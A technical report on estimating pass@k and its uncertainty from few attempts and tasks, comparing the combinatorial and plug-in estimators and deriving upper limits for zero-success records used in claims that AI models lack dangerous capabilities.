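# Estimating pass@k and its uncertainty from few attempts and few tasks

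## What pass@k measures, and what a claim of inability asks of it

Pass@k is the probability that an AI system solves a task at least once in k attempts. The measure is useful because language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. It comes from research on code generation, where tests can check whether a program works and the user can try again if it doesn't. Evaluators now also make repeated attempts when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as automating a cyberattack. Models usually fail these tests, and it is hard to decide how much failure is enough to conclude that a model cannot do the task.

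### Tasks, attempts and a success probability

A pass@k evaluation has N tasks, and the system makes n attempts at each. Each attempt is an independent run from the same starting point. A scorer, such as a set of software tests, a human grader or a second model with a marking scheme, marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and c is the number of successes on a task.

That record depends on p, the probability that a single attempt at the task succeeds, which nobody observes directly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define p for one task, one fixed configuration of the system and one grader. Running the system again can change the outcome but not p. A different model, prompt, set of tools or grader gives a different p, so "the difficulty of the task" always means its difficulty for this system under this grader.

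Pass@k for one task follows in two steps. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds in every other case:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. It fails if the system carries notes from one attempt into the next, or if all k attempts run on the same broken test machine.

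A suite's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values, but it is easy to average the success rates first by mistake. Suppose a suite has two tasks, one impossible for the system (p = 0) and one that it solves a fifth of the time (p = 0.2). At k = 10, the first task has pass@10 = 0 and the second has 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.893, so the suite's pass@10 is 0.446. Averaging the success rates first gives 0.1, and then 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.651. At k = 100, the correct value is 0.5 and the mistaken one is 0.99997 (own calculation). The suite's pass@k can never exceed 0.5 because one of its two tasks is impossible, and averaging the rates first hides this.

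The shortcut always overestimates pass@k when the tasks differ in p and k is at least 2, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at small p and then flattens. An overestimate is the cautious error for a claim of inability, but the shortcut can make a comparison of two models badly misleading.

### Where the measure comes from

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turns pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidates for each line. A search procedure then tried combinations of candidates, the most probable first, until one compiled and passed the public test cases or the trial budget ran out. The main measure, "success rate at B", was the fraction of test programs for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. The rate was 44.7% with 100 trials, compared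 with 25.6% for the single most probable translation.

Those trials were not independent, so no single p describes them. The search never tested the same combination twice, and the improved versions used compiler errors to avoid suspect lines. In the test set of problems held out from training, 44.8% of the programs had at least one line with no correct candidate, so the success rate could not exceed 55.2% at any budget. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same data and also measured the fraction of problems solved within B attempts per problem.

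The present form of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, an OpenAI language model trained further on public code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues credited the measure to Kulal and colleagues and applied it to repeated samples from one model. To do this, they created HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because the model had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. They drew 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k for k up to 100, using the combinatorial estimator, which this field now treats as the standard formula.

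Chen and colleagues print three of the problems with the probability that one sample from the largest Codex model passes. The easiest asks for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list (p = 0.9). Another asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions (p = 0.17). The hardest asks for a function that decodes a string whose letters an encoder has rotated in groups of three (p = 0.005). Putting those probabilities into the formula gives the following (own calculation):

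| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to each element | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Decode the rotated string | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

The system rarely solves the decoding problem in one attempt, but it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a better than even chance in 139. The list and summing problems have indistinguishable pass@k values at k = 100, though their values are far apart at k = 1.

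HumanEval as a whole behaves the same way. The largest Codex model scored 28.81% at k = 1, 46.81% at k = 10 and 72.31% at k = 100. If every problem had the average success rate of 28.81%, pass@10 would have been 96.7% (own calculation). Part of that gap could come from the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, because Chen and colleagues tuned it separately for different k. In a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. But temperature cannot account for much of the gap, because a mean rate of only 1.3% would produce 72.31% at k = 100 if all the problems were equally hard. The problems differ greatly in difficulty, and many have a p close to zero.

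The tuning result also means that an evaluator who picks the settings that do best on a single attempt, and then asks what 100 attempts would achieve, may be estimating the wrong p.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, which assumes that someone can recognise the attempt that passed. In the Codex paper, a version of the model with extra training produced at least one correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers picked one sample without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it was correct for 44.5% of problems. An attacker guessing at a way into a server finds out at once whether an attempt worked. Where checking is slow or expensive, pass@k overstates how much k attempts would help someone misusing the model.

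*Best Practice* (2026) makes the general point that the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and the mean over trials changes what an evaluation measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote this guidance for outside evaluators.

### Two sources of chance, two targets

Suppose an evaluator reports an average pass@10 of 0.45 on 20 tasks. If she reran the same tasks, some attempts that failed would succeed and the average would change. If she ran 20 new tasks of the same kind, the average would also change, probably by more, because the new tasks would have different success probabilities. Chance therefore affects both the outcomes of the attempts and the selection of tasks, and running more attempts reduces only the variation from the attempts.

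What counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The fixed-suite target is the average pass@k on exactly the N tasks tested. We would know it exactly if the system could make infinitely many attempts at each task. The task-population target is the average pass@k over a wider population of tasks, from which the N tested tasks are treated as random draws. Milletarì and Kundu point out that, for this target, knowing p exactly on every tested task still leaves uncertainty about the untested ones.

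In a simulated example for k = 1, they drew success probabilities for 20 imaginary tasks evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 0.4825. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and its target, was 0.020 when it included only chance in the attempts. For the same data and point estimate, it was 0.073, almost four times as large, when it also included chance in the choice of tasks.

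*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the same distinction. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, notes that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions, and that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure without stating which they mean.

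The population target assumes that tasks are sampled at random, which is questionable for dangerous-capability tasks. Experts write these tasks, often in families that share a theme or a piece of software, and they tend to write what they know how to score. Milletarì and Kundu call random sampling of tasks a modelling assumption for this reason, and warn that extra attempts do not correct an unrepresentative mix. Without the assumption, though, an evaluator can draw conclusions only about the fixed suite.

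### The statistical vocabulary

An estimator is a rule that turns the recorded successes into a guess at the target, called a point estimate. Bias is the difference between the average estimate, over many imagined repeats of the evaluation, and the true value. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance.

Running exactly k attempts at a task and recording whether any succeeded gives an unbiased estimate of the task's pass@k, but the estimate can have high variance because it is always either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to reduce this variance.

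A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure designed to capture the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. Coverage is the share of repeats in which the interval actually contains the true value, and it can differ from 95% when there are few tasks or few attempts. A one-sided 95% upper limit is a single number calculated to be at or above the true value in at least 95% of repeats. It doesn't limit how low the true value might be, which suits a question about danger because the concern is how high the value could be.

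The bootstrap computes an interval by resampling the observed data many times with replacement, recomputing the estimate on each resample, and taking the interval from the spread of the results. The analyst can resample attempts within each task (an attempt bootstrap) to simulate rerunning the same suite, or resample whole tasks with all their attempts (a task bootstrap) to simulate running a new suite.

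### What an inability claim needs

An inability claim is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, based on its failure on test tasks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, suggests using cheap automated tests to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and more expensive measurements if those tests are inconclusive or point to a risk. It also recommends that evaluators account for any gap between their effort to get the best performance out of the system and a threat actor's resources.

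Part of that gap comes from k. If an attempt costs $2 and an attacker has $2,000 to spend, the relevant figure is pass@1000, even if the evaluator paid for ten attempts. The rest comes from p, because an attacker may also find better prompts, write better tools or train the model further. Statistics on the recorded attempts can help account for a larger k, but not for a p that the evaluator never elicited.

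A low estimate of pass@k does not show that the true pass@k is low. If an evaluator makes ten attempts at the string-decoding problem, where p = 0.005, all ten fail with probability 0.995^10, or 95%. The estimates of p and of pass@k for every k are then zero, while the true pass@100 is 0.39 and the true pass@1000 is 0.993 (own calculation). Milletarì and Kundu note that the usual standard error is also zero when there are no successes, because it is calculated from the observed rate instead of the true one. The evaluator would therefore report 0 ± 0 for a problem that an attacker making 1,000 attempts would almost certainly solve.

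A claim of inability requires an upper limit on pass@k that is low enough to be reassuring when k is the number of attempts an attacker could make. A limit at k = 1 is enough only if someone converts it to a limit at that larger k, because a small probability of success per attempt can become a large probability of at least one success over many attempts.

Even a valid limit on average pass@k may hide a task that the system solves reliably. If a system solves one task out of 20 on every attempt and never solves the other 19, its average pass@k is 5% at every k, and whether that is reassuring depends on what the one task is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, though its guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

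A limit on pass@k for the fixed suite covers only the tasks in it, and an attacker will bring others. To cover those tasks, the evaluator needs either a limit for the task population, which assumes the test tasks were drawn from it at random, or a separate argument that the test tasks are no harder than the real ones. For tests that try to defeat a model's safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly asks that stand-in tasks be at least as easy to achieve as the real-world outcomes they represent. No number of attempts can establish this, so the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) must include an argument for it.

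## Theory for one task: the combinatorial estimator, its bias and its variance

An evaluator who has made n attempts at a task and counted c successes can estimate the task's pass@k with either of two formulas. Chen and colleagues used the combinatorial estimator for Codex:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b exceeds a. The plug-in estimator puts the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for pass@k:

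1 − (1 − c/n)^k

If one of ten attempts succeeds, the combinatorial estimate of pass@5 is 0.50 and the plug-in estimate is 0.41 (own calculation, like every later figure for n = 10 and k = 5). Chen and colleagues correctly say that the combinatorial estimator is unbiased and warn that the plug-in estimator is biased. But bias is only one part of an estimator's error, and for a single task the plug-in estimator can have the smaller overall error.

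### Counting subsets

To estimate pass@5 from ten attempts at a task, the combinatorial estimator scores every possible set of five attempts as 1 if at least one succeeded and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. If an evaluator scored only one set, her estimate might depend on which five attempts she picked.

There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts from ten. If only one of the ten succeeded, C(9, 5) = 126 of those subsets contain only failures. The other 126 contain the success, so the pass@5 estimate is 126/252 = 0.50. In general, with c successes in n attempts, C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) subsets contain only failures, so the pass@k estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

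Walder and Karkhanis (2025) use this picture to prove that the estimator is unbiased in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, a paper on training models to maximise pass@k. Any given subset, such as the first k attempts, consists of k independent attempts, so it contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k. Each subset's score of 0 or 1 therefore has expected value pass@k, and so does the average of the scores. The subsets overlap heavily, so their scores are correlated, but correlation affects only the variance of the average.

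The proof assumes that the evaluator fixes n in advance. If she instead keeps sampling until the first success, c/n overestimates pass@1 on average. With p = 0.1, for example, its mean is 0.256 (own calculation). Stopping at the first success saves money but requires a different estimator.

Computing the formula directly is awkward because the binomial coefficients are enormous. For the 200 samples and k = 100 of the Codex evaluation, C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues therefore print a short program that cancels the common factors and multiplies the rest term by term. Writing out the factorials and cancelling gives

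C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

with one factor for each success. If fewer than k attempts failed, every subset contains a success and the program can return 1 at once. For c = 2 in the running example, the product is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 0.222, so the estimate is 0.778. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so nothing overflows.

The subset argument also covers graders that award partial credit. Walder and Karkhanis replace "at least one success" with the best score among k attempts and again average over all subsets. After sorting the n scores from lowest to highest, the score in position i is the best in C(i − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) subsets, and that fraction is its weight. If four attempts score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the weights for k = 2 are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the expected best of two attempts is 0.70 (own calculation).

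### Why the plug-in estimator is too low

The following table gives both estimates for each possible count when n = 10 and k = 5. It also gives the probability of each count if the true p is 0.1, in which case the true pass@5 is 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410.

| Successes c | Probability | Combinatorial | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
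| 3 | 0.057 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 0.002 | 0.996 or more | 0.969 or more |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.410 | 0.349 |

The combinatorial estimates average exactly the true value, and the plug-in estimates average six points too low. The plug-in estimate is never higher than the combinatorial one in any row. With one success in ten attempts, the combinatorial estimator computes the chance of picking five failures in a row as 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.50, because each failure it picks leaves fewer to pick next. The plug-in estimator uses 9/10 every time, as if the evaluator put each attempt back before picking again. It gets 0.59, so its pass@5 estimate is lower. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Its plug-in estimator also draws from the recorded runs with replacement,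 which wrongly treats a reused run as a new one.

Jensen's inequality gives the same result without any counting. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave for k of at least 2, so it flattens as p rises. The observed rate c/n equals p on average but varies around it. Because of the curve's shape, a rate that is too high raises the estimate by less than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it. Substituting c/n for p therefore gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average.

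The size of the bias depends on how sharply the curve bends and how widely c/n scatters. Writing q for 1 − p, a standard second-order approximation gives

bias ≈ −k(k − 1) × p × q^(k−1) / (2n)

For the example, this gives −0.066, close to the exact −0.061. Doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the bias. But because of the factor k(k − 1), a large n doesn't help much if k is also large. The string-decoding problem from the Codex paper has p = 0.005 and a true pass@100 of 0.39. With 200 samples, the plug-in estimate would average only 0.33 (own calculation).

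This error is dangerous when an evaluator claims that a system can't do something, because the evaluator will on average report less capability than the system has. Averaging success rates across tasks before computing pass@k causes an error in the opposite direction, but an evaluator who makes both mistakes can't assume that they cancel.

### Fewer than k attempts

The combinatorial estimator needs at least k attempts, since otherwise there are no subsets of size k to average over. A short proof shows that no other formula can give an unbiased estimate from fewer than k attempts either.

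An estimator assigns some number g(c) to each possible count c. Its expected value is the sum, over c from 0 to n, of

g(c) × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c)

Every term is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so the sum is too, whatever values the evaluator chooses for g. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. Two polynomials that agree for every p between 0 and 1 must have the same coefficients, so the sum cannot equal the target for every p when n is smaller than k.

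For example, suppose n = 1 and k = 2. An estimator that returns g(0) after a failure and g(1) after a success has expected value g(0) × (1 − p) + g(1) × p, which is a straight line in p. The target, 2p − p², is a curve. The line can meet the curve at no more than two values of p, so the estimator is biased at every other value.

Walder and Karkhanis obtain the result from a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950. For n independent yes-or-no trials with success probability p, a function of p has an unbiased estimator exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most n. Using the order of successes and failures as well as their number doesn't help, because the probability of any particular sequence is also a polynomial in p of degree n.

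So an estimate of pass@1000 from 100 attempts at a task always depends on something besides those attempts, such as an assumption about how success probabilities vary between tasks. That assumption may be good, but the 100 attempts at that task can't confirm it.

### Why no other unbiased estimator does better

When n is at least k, pass@k has many unbiased estimators. For k = 5 and ten attempts, scoring only the first five attempts gives one, and averaging the scores of the first five and the last five gives another. The combinatorial estimator has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators for every value of p. The proof uses two properties of the count c.

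The first property is sufficiency: once c is known, the order of the results carries no further information about p. If two attempts in ten succeeded, the successes are equally likely to have fallen in any of the 45 possible pairs of positions, whether p is 0.01 or 0.9. An estimator that depends on the order is therefore responding partly to noise. Replacing it with its average over all orders with the same c leaves its expected value alone and can only reduce its variance. (Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwell.)

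The other property is completeness, which means that a function of c has mean zero for every p only if it is zero for every c. Suppose the sum in the last subsection is zero for all p between 0 and 1. Dividing it by (1 − p)^n gives a polynomial in the odds p/(1 − p), with coefficients g(c) × C(n, c). This polynomial is zero for all positive odds, so all its coefficients are zero. Since C(n, c) is never zero, every g(c) must be zero.

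If two unbiased estimators depend only on c, their difference has mean zero for every p, so by completeness they are the same estimator. The combinatorial estimator is therefore the only unbiased estimator that depends on c alone. Any other unbiased estimator must use the order of the results, and averaging it over all orders gives the combinatorial estimator without raising the variance. This is an instance of the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem.

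In the running example with p = 0.1, scoring only five attempts gives a standard deviation of 0.492. Averaging the estimates from two separate halves of the ten attempts gives 0.348, and averaging over all 252 five-attempt subsets gives 0.327. Most of the improvement comes from using all ten attempts, while the last step adds a modest gain and takes only extra arithmetic.

The theorem covers only unbiased estimators built from a record of successes and failures. It doesn't rule out improvement from further information, such as the probability that the model assigned to its own output, or from biased estimators, which may add a little bias but reduce variance by more.

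### The exact variance

The estimator is one minus the share of subsets that contain only failures, so its variance equals the variance of that share. Because the share is an average over subsets, its variance is the average covariance over all pairs of subsets, including each subset paired with itself.

Two subsets of size k that share r attempts contain 2k − r different attempts in total. Both subsets consist entirely of failures only if all 2k − r attempts failed, which has probability q^(2k−r). If the subsets were independent, the probability would be q^k × q^k = q^(2k). The covariance is the difference, q^(2k−r) − q^(2k), which is zero when the subsets share no attempts.

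It remains to count the pairs. Fix one subset. A second subset that overlaps it in r attempts takes r of the k attempts inside the first and k − r of the n − k attempts outside it, which it can do in C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) ways out of C(n, k). The variance is therefore

Var = sum over r = 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (q^(2k−r) − q^(2k))

Milletarì and Kundu derive this for pass^k and then carry it over to pass@k by exchanging p and 1 − p. For the running example with p = 0.1, the sum has five terms:

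| Attempts in common, r | Share of pairs | Covariance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 0.397 | 0.082 | 0.0325 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.130 | 0.0514 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.183 | 0.0181 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.242 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | | 0.1068 |

The variance of 0.1068 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.327. Most of the variance comes from pairs of subsets that share two or three attempts. The 252 subsets provide much less information than 252 independent ones would, because a typical pair shares about half its attempts.

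If n = k, there is only one subset, which overlaps itself in all k attempts, so the formula reduces to q^k × (1 − q^k). This is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with probability 1 − q^k. If k = 1, the formula reduces to pq/n, the variance of an observed rate.

For large n there is a simpler approximation:

Var ≈ k² × p × q^(2k−1) / n

Walder and Karkhanis derive this expression from Hoeffding's general theory of averages over subsets, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) give the same one in *MaP*, a paper on tracking a model's progress during training. Intuitively, a small error in the observed rate c/n is multiplied by the slope of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k at p, which is k × q^(k−1). The variance of the rate, pq/n, is therefore multiplied by the slope squared. On a hard task, q is close to 1 and the slope is close to k, so an error of one percentage point in the success rate becomes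 an error of nearly k points in pass@k, as long as k × p is small.

The approximation is always too low when k is at least 2, because it equals the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, and the exact variance is above that limit. The shortfall is small in the running example (a standard deviation of 0.311 against the true 0.327) but serious at p = 0.5, where the approximation gives 0.049 and the exact formula gives 0.074. There is little reason to prefer the approximation on a modern computer, since the exact sum has only k terms.

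Wang and colleagues use the approximation to argue that pass@k is a steadier score than a single output. By their calculation, moving from one attempt to pass@k with n attempts divides the variance by n / (k² × q^(2k−2)). This reduces the variance only when n exceeds k² × q^(2k−2), so switching to pass@k doesn't guarantee a steadier score. In the running example, k² × q^(2k−2) is 10.8 and n is 10, so there is no reduction. The exact variance is 0.107 for the pass@5 estimate from ten attempts and 0.09 for a pass@1 estimate from one attempt. However, the pass@5 estimate has a much smaller error relative to the quantity it estimates, which is four times as large.

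Their experiments fit this. They trained three models and measured how consistently scores on four benchmarks rose during training. Replacing pass@1 with pass@16 made the rise more consistent in eight of the twelve model-benchmark combinations and less consistent in four.

Both variance formulas require the true p, which the evaluator doesn't know. Milletarì and Kundu substitute the observed rate c/n and take the square root to estimate the standard error. With ten attempts, this estimate is unreliable. In the running example, where the true standard error is 0.327, the evaluator would report 0.327 after one success, 0.289 after two and 0.209 after three.

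### Bias against variance

Mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, combines both kinds of error. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. For one task with n = 10, k = 5 and p = 0.1, it compares as follows:

| | Variance | Bias squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial | 0.107 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Plug-in | 0.082 | 0.004 | 0.086 |

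The plug-in estimator is more accurate for one task. Its estimates vary less because successes raise them less, and with so few attempts the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. The running example also favors it slightly, because the most common count is one success, which makes both the observed rate and the plug-in estimate exactly right. The combinatorial estimator cannot return a value near the true 0.41 from ten attempts, since the possible values on either side are 0 and 0.50. It is too low in 35% of evaluations and too high in the other 65%, and it is unbiased only in the sense that these errors average to zero.

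The order reverses when the evaluator averages over enough tasks. Suppose she has N tasks, each with p = 0.1. Averaging divides the variance by N, because chance errors on different tasks partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce the plug-in estimator's downward bias, which is the same on every task. The mean squared error is 0.107/N for the combinatorial estimator and 0.082/N + 0.0037 for the plug-in estimator, so the combinatorial estimator has the lower error with seven or more tasks.

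| Tasks averaged | Root mean squared error, combinatorial | Root mean squared error, plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.292 |
| 20 | 0.073 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.067 |

With 100 tasks, nearly all of the plug-in estimator's error is bias, so adding more tasks would barely reduce it. These figures measure error for the fixed suite only.

The crossing point of seven is specific to this example and would change with n, k and p. A real suite also mixes tasks with different values of p. Tasks that the system never solves or always solves add no error to either estimator. The other estimator's bias has the same sign on all remaining tasks, so the combinatorial estimator has the lower error in a large enough suite that contains some of them.

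For a claim of inability based on three or four dangerous-capability tasks, lower mean squared error is a poor reason to choose the plug-in estimator. Mean squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, but underestimates are the more serious error for such a claim. It is safer to report the combinatorial estimate together with the count c, so that readers can compute either estimate.

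### How many attempts to make

The combinatorial estimator works with n = k, but its variance is then that of a single yes-or-no result. How much larger n should be depends on how much error the evaluator can accept, and there is little published advice. Fang, Liu and colleagues recommend n of at least 2k to 4k in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026). Their paper is about diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden words over several passes, and the advice comes from an appendix that checks the noise in their own results.

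They made 32 attempts per problem for k up to 16 with one model, and 128 attempts for k up to 32 with another. For each setting they found the value of p that makes the variance largest, assumed that every problem in a benchmark had that value, and computed the resulting 95% margin of error for the benchmark average, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Problems | n = 32, k = 16 | n = 128, k = 32 |
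|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 974 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 500 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±5.0 | ±3.4 |
| AIME 2024 or 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | not given | ±7.9 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that 2k to 4k attempts are enough to separate their measurements from sampling noise. They argue that real errors will be smaller than these margins, because p is rarely at its worst value on every problem and is often exactly zero on hard ones. The first reason is sound, but the second is harder to establish, since a problem with no successes in 128 attempts may still have a small positive p.

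Their conclusion is reasonable for benchmarks with hundreds of problems but weak for AIME. On AIME 2024, their new method beats the three alternatives by 2 to 5 points of pass@k, but the worst-case margin is 7.9 points on each score and about 11 points on the difference between two scores. The true margins are surely smaller, but the appendix doesn't show that they are smaller than the 2 to 5 point gaps.

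A small suite has the same problem. When k is large, two random subsets share a fraction of about k/n of their attempts, and the exact variance is close to Q^(2 − k/n) − Q², where Q is the probability that k attempts all fail. Choosing the worst Q gives the following for any large k (own calculation):

| Attempts per task | Worst-case standard deviation, one task | 95% margin for the average of 20 tasks |
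|---|---|---|
| n = k | 0.50 | ±22 points |
| n = 2k | 0.32 | ±14 points |
| n = 4k | 0.22 | ±10 points |
| n = 10k | 0.14 | ±6 points |

The error is largest when the true pass@k is between 0.4 and 0.5. Doubling the attempts from k to 2k removes about a third of the error, and doubling them again removes about another third, so the advice to run 2k to 4k attempts covers the range where extra attempts help most. Even at 4k, the estimate for a 20-task suite can be off by ten points through chance in the attempts alone.

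The variance gives another reason to make at least 2k attempts. It is a polynomial in p of degree 2k, so by the argument above it has an unbiased estimate only if n is at least 2k. That estimate is F² − C(n − c, 2k) / C(n, 2k), where F is the share of size-k subsets that contain only failures. With fewer attempts, an evaluator can still substitute c/n for p in the variance formula, but the resulting estimate is biased.

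Walder and Karkhanis saw a related effect in training. They sampled n = 16 attempts per problem and adjusted the model to raise its pass@k for a chosen k. Their estimate of which direction to adjust the model became noisier as k approached n. They suggest this noise is why pass@k was hard to improve with an earlier method, which requires n = k.

For dangerous-capability tasks, the difficulty is usually that pass@k is small. Suppose the true pass@k is 0.05 and the evaluator makes 4k attempts. The standard deviation of her estimate is about 0.11, which is half the worst case but twice the value she is trying to measure. All 4k attempts fail with probability 0.95^4, or 81%, and her estimate is then zero (own calculation). The rule of 2k to 4k attempts keeps the error small in percentage points, which suits a comparison between two capable models, but measuring a small pass@k takes many more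 attempts.

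## Theory for zero successes: what a small suite can rule out

A claim that a model can't solve a task usually rests on a record with no successes. The estimates and their usual standard error are then zero even though p may be positive, as with the string-decoding problem from the Codex paper. A bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling a column of zeros produces only zeros. With that problem's p of 0.005, 100 attempts all fail 61% of the time (own calculation), and 1,000 attempts all fail about 0.7% of the time, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026).

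Doctors had to interpret zero observed events long before AI evaluators did. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations, for example, can't conclude that the operation is free of risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) briefly traces the question from medicine to reliability engineering and safety certification, where engineers often monitor many components and see no failures. The usual answer is to report how large the event's probability could be, given that it hasn't happened yet.

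### An upper limit when every attempt fails

For n = 100, the probability (1 − p)^n that every attempt fails is 37% if p is 0.01, 5% if p is 0.0295 and 0.6% if p is 0.05. A long run of failures is therefore unlikely if p is large, and the evaluator has to choose how low this probability must be to rule out a value of p.

The Clopper-Pearson method draws it at 5% for a one-sided 95% limit. The upper limit U is the value of p at which n straight failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

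(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true p is larger than U, the probability that all n attempts fail is below 5%, so an evaluator who reports "p is at most U" after n failures makes a false report in fewer than 5% of evaluations. With c successes, U is the value of p at which c or fewer successes would have a probability of 5%. One success in 100 attempts raises U from 3.0% to 4.7% (own calculation).

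Statisticians call the method exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its coverage is at least 95%, and often higher. When every attempt fails, the limit depends only on the number of attempts. Zero is the lowest possible count, so 100 attempts can never give a limit below 2.95%, even for a system with no chance of success.

The "rule of three" approximates the same limit as 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the exact limit, U = 1 − e^(−2.996/n), is slightly lower. With ten attempts the rule gives 30% and the exact limit is 25.9%; with 100 attempts they are 3% and 2.95%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods,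 the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and its origin is unknown. Drug regulators still ask for it when a side effect never occurred in the trials, though the review warns that it can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. Applied to a small suite of AI tasks, it can likewise suggest a higher success rate than the true one.

An evaluator can also use the formula to choose a sample size before testing. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) does this for a detector of AI-written text. To get a limit below 0.1% on the false alarm rate, an auditor needs 2,995 human-written documents and no false alarms. The proposition requires the auditor to fix the sample size in advance and the documents to be independent, and the same conditions apply to attempts at a task.

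An evaluator who fixes the number of attempts in advance can still stop early. If she plans 299 attempts to claim that p is below 1%, she can stop at the first success because she can no longer make that claim. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* works out how such a rule behaves. A claim that p is below 0.5% takes 598 consecutive failures, which a system with p = 0.01 would produce only about 0.25% of the time. But she can't restart the count after each success, because any system that sometimes fails will eventually produce 299 failures in a row.

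*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper-Pearson limits to samples from a language model and points out that the lower limit is zero, and therefore useless, when no sample is harmful. This is a drawback for proving that a model produces harmful text, but the upper limit is informative even when every attempt fails.

### One task, the suite, and the population

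If every attempt in a suite fails, the result can support three different claims, each with its own limit. The derivations below are this report's own calculations and apply when k is no larger than n.

The simplest claim concerns one task that the evaluator chose in advance. Pass@k rises with p, so she can put the limit on p into the formula for pass@k:

pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − U)^k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

If the evaluator makes only k attempts, the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. It is 78% with 2k attempts, 53% with 4k and 26% with 10k. Lowering it to 5% takes about 58 times k attempts. In the earlier example of an attacker who spends $2,000 on 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would have to spend about $117,000 on a single task, without a success, to show that the attacker's chance is at most 5%.

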